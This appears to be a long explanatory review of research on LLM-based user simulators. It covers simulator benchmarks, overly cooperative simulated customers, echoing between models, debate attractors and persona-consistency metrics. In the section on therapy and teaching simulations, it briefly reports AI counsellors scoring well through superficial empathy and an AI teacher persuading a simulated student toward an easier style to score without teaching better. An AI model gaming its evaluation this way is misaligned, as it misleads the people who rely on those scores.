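DeepSeek-V3.1 came first with 76.0, the average of its six scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 87.8 and 74.3). The 87.8 is its ECE of 0.122 converted to a score, 100 × (1 − 0.122). People don't score 100 either, because they differ from one another. When the researchers compared the three human groups with each other, they got 92.9, a more realistic ceiling.

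| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Eval | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.069 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.122 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.196 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.331 | 70.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 48.1 | 72.8 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 75.7 | 0.088 | 67.4 |
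| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.212 | 59.9 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.215 | 46.5 |

Stronger models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash but scored 13 points lower, and Claude Opus 4 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General ability and the index rose together only within the GPT family. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, five of the simulators finished in the same order, except that GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini changed places.

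All of these models are old by late 2026, but a newer one did little better. *MIMESIS* reports a score of 76.7 for GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose model it tested, on a version of the index without the survey part. On the five remaining parts, the scores in the table work out to 76.3 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 92.0 for people. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may differ in other ways. Two small models trained specifically to play users scored about 80.

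### An easy customer and a generous critic

The agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer what the agent needs, cooperate when it makes mistakes and never become really annoyed. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't remove these habits one at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes.

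Agents had success rates below 63.6% with the four simulators trained specially to imitate people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble with complicated instructions rather than to greater realism, and the simulators' low index scores support that explanation. A simulator can therefore make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to how real customers behave.

Simulated users also rated the agent more favorably than real users did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 in detail because its agreement with human ratings was close to the average for the models. When asked whether the agent felt human-like, with no, partially and yes as the options, it averaged 1.11 steps higher than people on the two-step scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, and its overall score was higher than people's by 18% of the scale. The one exception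 was task completion, which it rated slightly lower than people did.

In 70.6% of the conversations that the database-checking program marked as failures, the human customer thought the task had succeeded. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is therefore a gap in database results, and the gap in satisfaction might be different.

### What the index can miss

Weighting the parts of the index equally affects the ranking. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest ECE of the 31 simulators, so it came closest to reproducing the agent's success rate with people. GPT-5.1's ECE was nearly four times as large, yet it ranks higher because its simulated customers behaved more like people in other respects. MiniMax-M2.5 is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants a trustworthy success rate. The index also counts words per turn twice, under style and under information. The survey part barely affects the order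 because 26 of the 31 simulators scored between 70 and 79 on it.

The behavioural scores compare group averages, which can match even when no simulated customer behaves like a real one. If 29% of all turns are very short, every customer might write a few short messages, or a minority might write only short ones. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), a simulator that followed a single fixed behaviour program, called Fragment, scored 79.6 on the shop tasks, while the benchmark's default simulator scored 72.0. A fixed program can hardly reproduce the variety of real customers, so its higher score may reflect only a closer match to their average behaviour.

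Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the index by deliberately breaking a simulator. The simulations were based on real sessions, and the simulated users worked with AI agents on websites, games and other projects. In one broken version the users approved faulty work, and in another they stated all their requirements in the first two messages. The researchers measured how often the behavioural part of the index scored a normal conversation above a broken one, using 100 of each. The AUC was 0.55 for the users who approved faulty work and 0.61 for those who stated everything early, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. These were not customer-service tasks, and the index might do better on τ-bench.

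Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measure compares how often simulated and real users do things such as report a bug or request a change. It scored 1.00 and 0.96 on the same two faults but failed on a third, in which the researchers cut conversations short. The simulator's score rose because it had originally talked for longer than real users, and stopping it too early brought its averages closer to theirs.

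One remedy is to compare conversations one by one. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reuses 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study and checks whether each simulated customer succeeds or fails as the corresponding person did.

### Customers with something to lose

The human data in the index has a weakness too, because the participants were not real customers. They were paid to pursue a goal someone else had written, such as returning an air purifier they didn't own, and a real customer might have stopped caring halfway through. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations with poor role-play. When they checked it against their own verdicts on 51 conversations, it had rejected 6 of the 40 they considered good. If such a filter tends to remove the laziest and rudest participants, those who remain will be more cooperative than real customers, and the true gap between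 simulated and real users will be larger than the index suggests.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service instead of actors. The customers were parents looking for a partner for their child, and 793 of them paid. Chen stopped a sample of these conversations at several points and had Claude write the parent's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to a purchase.

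Among parents who never paid, the simulated ones seemed more open to buying than the real ones. Resistance appeared in 25.1% of the real messages, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share that seemed to be considering a purchase was 21.9% in the real messages and 40.1% in the simulated ones. Where one parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?". Parents seemed about to buy in 4.3% of messages in both sets.

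Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), the simulator's average error fell from 0.24 to almost nothing, but errors in opposite directions offset each other in that average. Simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen, and simulated buyers had become too reluctant.

Chen concludes that the simulator can't identify which parents should lose interest. That standard may be too strict, because the simulator was given only the conversation so far and not whether the parent later paid. Even a perfect imitation would make eventual non-buyers look somewhat too keen and eventual buyers somewhat too hesitant. The firmer evidence is that, without the extra instruction, the simulator showed less resistance than real parents in both groups.

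More recent models aren't always too agreeable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, simulating the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. On a smaller set of conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges, about twice as often as the real users.

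Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time when another model judged the assistant's position correct and 48.8% of the time when that model judged it incorrect. Real users pushed back 19.3% and 23.8% of the time. In one conversation, a real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, refuted it. A simulator could therefore match real users' overall rate of disagreement and still disagree at the wrong moments.

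### Everyday chats

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real chatbot conversations on subjects from nutrition to song writing. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six prompt-based simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102 and the seventh, UserLM, averaged 90. The prompt-based simulators also expressed more joy, praised the chatbot more and revealed more about themselves than real users did.

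When the researchers replaced "a human user" with a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, all three models they prompted wrote even more and moved further from real users in how much they disclosed. GPT-5.2 went from 659 words per conversation to 2,102. It took the same number of turns as real users, seven on average, so its messages averaged about 300 words, compared with about 21 for a person. With the plain persona, GPT-5.2 made apparent grammatical errors at close to the human rate, while GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 made less than a third as many as people did.

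### Twenty-four simulators and 500 kinds of behaviour

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared whole populations of real and simulated users without a fixed list of words. The study used 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model summarised what each user wanted, and each of 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in conversations with a new assistant.

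Another model described each user's behaviour, such as how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers, without mentioning the topic. The researchers converted these descriptions into embeddings and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. To check that the clusters were meaningful, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

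If P is the share of real users in each cluster and Q the share of simulated users, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ A) + ½ KL(Q ‖ A), where A = ½(P + Q) and KL(P ‖ A) = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / A(c)),

summed over the clusters c. It is 0 when simulated users fall into the clusters in the same proportions as real ones, and it grows both when they lack common human behaviour and when they show behaviour that is rare among people. For comparison, the researchers also measured the divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals.

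| Users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, the best simulator was about nine times as far from real users as other real users were, and the gap was wider on writing. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Many simulators closely resembled one another, so adding a second one may give a developer little extra variety. Mixing two that behaved differently sometimes helped. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together reached 0.226 on coding.

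The clusters also show that, on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting solutions and pointing out errors, but rarely produced the terse, commanding users common in real conversations. Mehri and colleagues call behaviour found mostly in simulated users "hallucinated". For this model, it consisted of friendliness, effusive thanks, and formal greetings and farewells.

Some of the measured gap may come from a difference in the assistants. The real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5, and people adapt to whatever they are talking to. The comparison between real users doesn't include this difference, so the gap makes the simulators look somewhat worse than they are.

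No simulator comes close to real users in either of the two large comparisons, but the rankings differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest divergence on coding, was 24th of 31 on the User-Sim Index. HumanLM-opinion, almost level with it on coding, came last on the index. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. A τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, order numbers and detailed instructions, while the coding users had only a goal to pursue. HumanLM-opinion's worst score on τ-bench, 19.5, was for how it gave out information.

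## What goes wrong when simulated people talk to one another?

Models that talk to one another tend to repeat themselves, slip into each other's roles and agree more than their personas would. In a simulated society, or when a simulated customer tests a booking assistant, every speaker is a model, so there is no person to notice an odd reply and object to it.

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) print part of a simulated car sale. The dealer asks $35,500 for a Toyota and $500 more for a backup camera. The customer replies as if selling the car, saying "I can include the backup camera for you" and offering the whole package for $35,000. A human dealer would question this, but the simulated dealer calls it a great deal and starts on the paperwork.

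### How small errors build up

Each model's reply becomes part of the text from which the other writes its next one. Language models continue the patterns in their input, so once a customer has talked like a dealer, both models become more likely to carry on in the same way. Luo and Laban (2026) describe this feedback loop in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between two models. (A single model that writes both speakers' lines has a different problem, because it knows both characters' secrets.)

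*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what goes wrong. The researchers collected discussions of disputed statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified," among 2,788 people in the United States, divided into groups of four. Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, wrote a short public post, chatted for four minutes with each of the other three members in turn, and then privately rated their agreement again. The researchers built digital twins of participants from their demographics, first rating, reasons and first post.

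The simulated twins predicted people's opinions better when they continued the real transcripts than when they talked only to other twins. Some of this drop in accuracy is unavoidable, since a twin that is given different arguments from the real person may reasonably reach a different opinion.

### Stock phrases and attractors

Long conversations between models often end in a few habitual phrases and themes. Ko and Geiping (2026) study this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points. The researchers had models debate 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one speaker for and one against. Eight models debated copies of themselves (Claude Opus 4.5 for only ten turns, because of the cost), and the researchers also paired different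 models.

Simulated speakers told to take opposite sides in a debate agreed with each other more as the conversation went on. An LLM judge scored how far each message agreed with the previous one, from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite began a debate on school uniforms with arguments and ended it with thanks for an "enriching exchange". Two copies of Nemotron, debating violent video games, repeated slogans word for word, and Claude Opus's messages shrank to fragments such as "Stillness shared".

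To find out whether each model had its own attractor, Ko and Geiping converted the final message of every debate into an embedding. They subtracted the average embedding for the topic, which made a message about zoos comparable with one about taxes. For each model they then calculated a separation score,

S = d² / W,

where W is the average squared distance of the model's final messages from their own centre, and d² is the average squared distance between those messages and the final messages of the nearest other model. They take a score above 1 as a sign that the model ends up in a region of its own. All eight models passed, with scores from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

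However, no model could have failed, because S can never be less than 1. This follows from d² = W + W′ + D², where W′ is the other model's spread and D is the distance between the two centres. Two models whose final messages were scattered over exactly the same region would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

The silhouette score is better evidence. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items lie closer to their own group than to any other. It was 0.07 when the researchers grouped final messages by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The model therefore slightly affects where a debate ends. The pattern also held when they repeated some of the debates and when they removed the assigned sides.

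These scores describe all of a model's debates together, so they don't show what share of them ended in an attractor. For five of the eight models, debates on different topics ended further apart than they began, instead of collapsing into one. Ko and Geiping also cite a more dramatic case from an earlier model. Anthropic reported that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words.

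When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. The influence was often unequal. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. In a debate about mobile phones, Claude remarked that the two speakers had stopped debating and started solving problems together, and Gemini praised the insight and began to make similar remarks. In a simulated society, a character's manner may therefore depend partly on which models play the characters it talks to.

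### Customers who start selling

The car buyer who offered to include a camera is an example of echoing, in which a speaker abandons its role and takes on its partner's. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer and a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. The customer had a private budget and a list of requirements, and the seller had its stock and prices. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify each completed conversation by whether either speaker had switched roles. Human reviewers agreed with the classification in 91% of the 150 conversations they checked.

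Echoing occurred in 5 to 70% of sales conversations, depending on the model, and customers did it more than sellers. On average, it began between the seventh and eighth turns. In one conversation, a customer wanted battery cells, but the seller's catalogue had no details of them. The customer responded with a formal sales proposal, offering 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

A developer who counted only completed deals would miss the echoing, because 93% of the conversations ended in a deal. The exact rate of echoing is uncertain because it varies with the model used to detect it. On a shared sample, GPT-4o labelled 28% of conversations as echoing and GPT-4.1 labelled 46%.

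The shortest prompt may have caused some of the confusion. It begins "You are a customer agent" and mentions a commission, so a model could mistake the role for a job in customer service. But clearer prompts didn't solve the problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst case. It echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations under all three prompts, including one that said the customer was booking a room for itself and had no responsibility for the hotel's success. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't.

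Requiring each speaker to state its role in a separate field with every message helped more, and echoing fell to 9% among the GPT and Claude models tested. Echoing was also rarer in conversations between doctors and patients. Most models never did it there, but Llama-3.1-8B did in 30% of conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the doctor's clear authority keeps the roles distinct.

### Relabelling the speakers

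Some echoing may come from how software labels the transcript. Chat models learn from conversations in which each message is labelled "user" or "assistant", and they learn to write the assistant's messages. If two models read the same transcript with the same labels, the labels will be wrong for one of them, and that model may treat its partner's words as its own.

Luo and Laban correct this by storing each message under its speaker's name and relabelling the whole transcript before every turn. Before the client's turn, they label the client's earlier messages SELF and the responder's PARTNER, and they swap the labels before the responder's turn. The words and their order stay the same.

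Luo and Laban tested the method on conversations in which a client with a persona talks to a responder about the client's problem. They used every pairing of GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. With ordinary labels, human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing. Rates were highest with GPT-4o mini as the client, at 57% or more with every partner. In one example, for which the paper doesn't name the models, the client asked for help with financial planning, and on its next turn asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later the client offered emotional support, and the responder thanked it.

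With the new labels, the annotators found no echoing. An LLM judge still flagged 3 to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so the true rate may not be zero, but the improvement is large by either count. Echoing fell even though relabelling left the feedback loop in place, which suggests that confusing labels caused most of the echoing in this experiment. They are unlikely to be the only cause, because echoing was still common in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiment, where each speaker kept its own history and received its partner's messages as input. Luo and Laban also suspect assistant bias, since a model trained to give advice may revert to giving it when it plays someone who needs advice.

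They also measured persona drift. Before the conversation, they asked the client three questions, about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation at this stage of life. They repeated the questions at set points during the conversation, in a separate call to the model so that the answers wouldn't enter the transcript. If A₀ is the first answer to a question, Aₜ is the answer at turn t and E converts text into an embedding, then

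drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)).

Drift starts at 0 and grows as the answers diverge in meaning. Across 50 personas with three conversations each, relabelling reduced drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and question. The smallest of these reductions could easily be due to chance.

The effect on drift is much smaller than the effect on echoing, perhaps because the questions test how a client describes itself. A client can describe its values the same way throughout and still give budgeting advice. The measure also compares the client with its own first answer, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues' consistency metrics can check lines against the persona itself. So a client who is out of character throughout has no drift, while one who sensibly calms down after a helpful conversation has some.

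### Too much agreement

Simulated people also reach agreement without much reason to. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small Llama models held 362 debates with no instruction to seek consensus. After three rounds, their final positions had an average similarity of 0.88, and the similarity was even higher in seven-round debates. But people change their minds in discussions too, so these results need a human comparison.

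In a study by Chuang and colleagues, the spread of private opinions within a group of people (the standard deviation on a six-point scale) fell by 0.10 over the discussion. Among digital twins run on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 0.34. Fine-tuning the model on other groups' discussions reduced the drop to 0.06, slightly less than among people.

One participant distrusted the mainstream news at both the start and the end, but their simulated twin said it had changed its mind and went from the lowest rating to the highest. Real participants also tended to move towards the opinions of the people they talked to, but less than the twins did.

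### Do stated opinions predict behaviour?

A simulated person who gives in too easily may still answer a survey convincingly. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether survey answers predict what simulated people say to one another. For each of nine topics, from taxes and immigration to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, they created 4,800 simulated Americans by combining age, gender, region, type of community and education with different amounts of guidance on what to think about the topic. Some were given no guidance, some a hint such as "You are a liberal Democrat", and some a firm stance, such as liking taxes "immensely".

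Each simulated person first took a survey alone. Its preference was how much it agreed, from 1 to 5, with a statement such as "Remote work is a good idea". Its openness was how many of nine questions it answered yes to, such as whether it often second-guessed its choices after hearing another opinion. The researchers then paired simulated people with different combinations of preference, openness and instructions and let them talk for up to five turns each. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, scored each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

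Mooney and colleagues tested nine open-weight models against six predictions from research on human attitudes and persuasion. The middle column gives the results for the largest model, Gemma-3-12B.

| Prediction | Result for Gemma-3-12B | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls as preferences diverge | Fell from 3.76 to 1.90 | 5 of 9 |
| More open pairs agree more | They did | 7 of 9 |
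| Firm stances raise agreement between like-minded pairs and lower it between opposed ones | Rose by 0.48 and by 0.20 | 1 of 9 |
| A shared dislike unites people as much as a shared liking | 2.6 for dislike, 4.8 for liking | 0 of 9 |
| The topic makes no difference when preferences match | Differences of up to 0.71 | 0 of 9 |
| Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | They agreed most | 1 of 9 |

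So the models reproduced the broad trends but not the finer predictions. The failure can be visible in a single conversation. One simulated man made two statements that conflict, though either would be believable alone. He completely agreed in the survey that beaches are better than mountains, but when his partner spoke up for the mountains, he replied that he liked both "but the mountains are where I'm from".

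### Is the yardstick secure?

The gap between shared likes and shared dislikes is the most striking result, because people who share a dislike also agree with each other. The judge seems to have treated two people who both answered "no" to the opening question as if they were disagreeing. In one conversation that Mooney and colleagues print, both speakers prefer autumn and complain about spring, and the judge gives them 2 out of 5. In another, both oppose immigration and end with a score of 1. Two mountain lovers who named what they liked, instead of rejecting beaches, scored 5. This error probably accounts for some of the gap between 2.6 and 4.8. It could also explain some of the differences between topics, which were largest among pairs with a shared dislike.

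The openness score is also flawed. One of its nine questions is whether the person is comfortable disagreeing with others, and another is whether they stand firm on well-researched decisions. A yes to either suggests a less open person but raises the score. This weakens the finding that the least open opponents agreed most.

Firm stances are harder to judge because it is unclear how real people who hold them would behave. Mooney and colleagues expect opposed pairs to move further apart, partly because a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper found that committed partisans became more extreme after reading evidence. Chatting with a stranger may have a different effect. Chuang and colleagues' participants tended to move towards their partners, although nobody had told them to hold firm. The extra 0.20 is also small, and the comparison pools all nine topics, so a different mix of topics could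 account for some of it.

The least secure prediction is that topics make no difference. Two people who strongly oppose free healthcare may do so for different reasons and have more to argue about than two Pepsi drinkers. The test also fails a model for any statistically detectable difference, however small. A fairer test would compare the model with people who took the same survey and then had the same conversations, scored by the same judge.

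All nine models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models available in late 2026. Among these nine, the larger ones did better on the simplest prediction, that agreement falls as preferences diverge. This happened reliably in five of the six models with at least three billion parameters and in none of the three smaller ones. Larger models were not clearly better on the four harder predictions. Two eight-billion-parameter models passed one each, and Gemma-3-12B failed all four.

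## How is consistency with a persona measured, and can a model be trained for it?

Mooney and colleagues compared a simulated man's survey answers with a later conversation and found that he contradicted himself. A more common method is to have an LLM judge check each line against the persona. Abdulhai and colleagues used such a judge's scores as rewards to train a small model, which became far more consistent. But when other researchers questioned their trained model at length, it rarely answered the question, although it didn't contradict itself often.

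### Three measures

Abdulhai and colleagues had one model play a person and another play a conversation partner, a teacher or a therapist. A third model, Llama-3.1-70B, was the judge. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge found y consistent with x and 0 if it did not. P is the persona, and r₁ to r_T are the simulated person's lines.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona:

C = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ).

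The judge reads each line on its own, without the rest of the conversation.

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that conflict with nothing the same speaker said earlier:

C = (1/(T − 1)) Σ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T.

The minimum covers all lines i before t, so a single conflict with an earlier line reduces a line's score to 0. The judge doesn't see the persona for this measure.

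Question-and-answer consistency tests what the simulated person believes. The judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the persona, each with a correct answer aₖ. The simulated person answers them repeatedly as the conversation goes on. If âₜ,ₖ is its answer to question k after line t, then

C = (1/(TK)) Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜ,ₖ), summed over all lines and questions.

Abdulhai and colleagues used five questions with five options each. The persona description is still in the prompt when the model answers, so a wrong answer suggests that the conversation has overridden the description.

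### One patient, three scores

Suppose a persona describes Daniel, a 41-year-old bus driver with depression who sleeps badly, avoids his friends and doubts that therapy can help. The table scores five lines from an invented therapy session. To keep the example short, it uses only two questions: how well Daniel sleeps and whether he thinks therapy can help.

| Daniel's line | Fits the persona | Fits his earlier lines | Correct answers (of 2) |
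|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I'm awake at three most nights." | 1 | – | 2 |
| 2. "I haven't called my friends in months." | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3. "You know, this is really helping. I feel great." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. "I'll ring everyone tonight and throw a party." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. "Anyway, I always sleep like a log." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prompt-to-line consistency is 2/5, or 0.4. Line-to-line consistency is 3/4, or 0.75, and question-and-answer consistency is 6/10, or 0.6.

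Lines 3 and 4 account for most of the difference. They contradict Daniel's persona but not anything he has said, since a man who has neglected his friends can decide to ring them. The reverse can happen with details the persona doesn't specify. If Daniel mentioned two sisters and later said he was an only child, both lines would fit the persona, and only line-to-line consistency would fall.

In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' conversations, the partner of Deborah, a simulated woman from West Virginia, praised the parks around Duluth. Deborah repeated the sentence word for word, then kept repeating it as if she lived there. Her lines about Duluth contradicted her persona but were consistent with one another.

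A judge that sees each line in isolation can also miss errors. In his persona, Ethan works on sustainability for a Wisconsin brewery, but he said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. The judge flagged this line and the next one, about a cliff rescue. It then passed three lines about his invented employer's wilderness programmes, which on their own suit a man who loves the outdoors.

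### How consistent were the untrained models?

Abdulhai and colleagues tested three small instruction-tuned models on about 39,000 lines of dialogue. In open conversation, the personas were life stories like Ethan's. In education, they were students with one of 27 learning styles, such as learning through stories. In mental health, they were patients such as Alex, an IT technician who attributes all his success to luck.

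| Task | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Question-and-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Llama 8B | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| | Gemma 2B | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Mental health | Llama 8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| | Gemma 2B | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Open conversation | Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
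| | Gemma 2B | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |

Abdulhai and colleagues found Llama's conversations much more varied than Mistral's, and a speaker who says more varied things has more chances to be inconsistent. Llama's low scores therefore don't necessarily make it the worst simulator.

Simulated depressed patients were often "cured" after a few turns, and larger models had trouble with the role too. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B scored at least 0.946 on prompt-to-line consistency as students and conversation partners, but only 0.639 and 0.459 as patients. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that assistant bias makes the models too cheerful for a depressed patient.

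These models are old by late 2026, but the problem persists. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated therapy clients who disclose too readily and resolve their core issues within one session. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) reports that superficial empathy is enough to earn a high score with such clients. They therefore make AI counsellors look better than they are. Teaching simulations have a similar weakness. In earlier work that Abdulhai and colleagues cite, a simulated student was easily persuaded to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, so the AI teacher could score well without teaching better.

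### Does the judge agree with people?

To check the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues had thirty people rate lines from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. According to their tables, the judge agreed with the raters 80% of the time on average. In open conversation, agreement was 94.3% for line-to-line consistency, the highest figure, but 49.6% for question-and-answer consistency, which is about chance level.

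The human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It averaged 0.303 among the human raters and 0.552 between the judge and the humans. The judge therefore did at least as well as another human rater would, but this is a weak standard because the human raters agreed only weakly about what counts as consistent.

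The exact figures are uncertain. In the text of the same paper, the average agreement is 76.7% between judge and humans and 69.2% among humans, with kappas of 0.400 and 0.063. The judge agrees with humans more than they agree with each other in both the text and the tables, but a kappa of 0.063 would mean that the human raters hardly agreed beyond chance. One table entry also pairs the 49.6% agreement with a kappa of 0.504, which is impossible if both figures describe the same ratings, because kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement.

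Some of the judge's printed verdicts contradict its own reasoning. One simulated student liked to connect ideas from different subjects, and the judge explained that each of five lines fitted this persona. But it ended three of the explanations with "YES", which meant the line contradicted the persona, so the student scored 0.4 instead of 1.

### Consistency as a reward

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama to be more consistent. They first fine-tuned it to predict the next line in the dialogues from all three models. They then used reinforcement learning, treating each whole utterance as one action. Given the conversation so far, the model wrote a line, and the judge's prompt-to-line verdict on that line was the reward. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the weights in small steps to keep training stable. The partner's model stayed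 fixed throughout.

They chose the prompt-to-line score because it took little compute and, they argue, was closest to human judgement. In their own tables, though, the judge agreed with people more often on line-to-line consistency (91% on average) than on prompt-to-line consistency (84%). A better reason for the choice is that prompt-to-line consistency usually had more room to improve.

The table compares the untrained model with versions trained in three ways. KTO, shown in the third column, trains the model on a fixed set of lines labelled good or bad instead of on new conversations.

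| Prompt-to-line consistency | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Education | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that PPO increased consistency by 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6%. These are relative increases. In open conversation, for example, consistency rose from 0.619 to 0.981 (0.981 / 0.619 = 1.585). Their headline result is a reduction in *inconsistency* of over 55%. Inconsistency is 1 − C, so in open conversation it fell from 0.381 to 0.019, a reduction of 95%. By the same calculation, it fell by 97% in education and 72% in mental health. The headline is therefore true but understates the result. It may come from the 58.5% figure, which is the increase in consistency.

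Reinforcement learning (PPO) accounts for only part of this improvement. In open conversation, fine-tuning alone had already reached a consistency of 0.980, and PPO added 0.001. PPO helped mainly in education, where fine-tuning made almost no difference, and in mental health, where fine-tuning made the simulated patients less consistent.

The test conditions also favoured the trained model, because the new conversations used existing personas and the scores came from the same kind of judge that had supplied the rewards. A model can learn to fit a judge's quirks, and this judge had agreed with people on only about three-quarters of prompt-to-line verdicts in open conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of ten dialogues supported the improvement.

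GPT-4o mini also rated the quality of ten conversations per task after training. The conversation partners scored 96% for coherence and 72% for adapting to the other speaker, while the patients scored 50% and 40%. The untrained model has no such ratings, so it is unclear whether training made the patients this rigid or they already were.

### When a persona ought to change

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with their own method, which is that real people change their minds and the reward may penalise simulated people for doing the same. A judge that compares every line with a fixed description can't tell whether a simulated patient no longer seems depressed because the model has lost track of the persona or because the patient has begun to recover.

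One of their simulated patients, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and considers talking about them a waste of time. The therapist is instructed to push gently past surface answers. Henry dismisses "therapy-nonsense" at first, but by his fifth line he admits he is afraid of being exposed as less put together than he pretends to be. The judge marked that line inconsistent. The line could be a failure, since few guarded men open up so quickly, or it could be the progress therapy is meant to produce. The persona doesn't settle the question because it doesn't specify what would change Henry.

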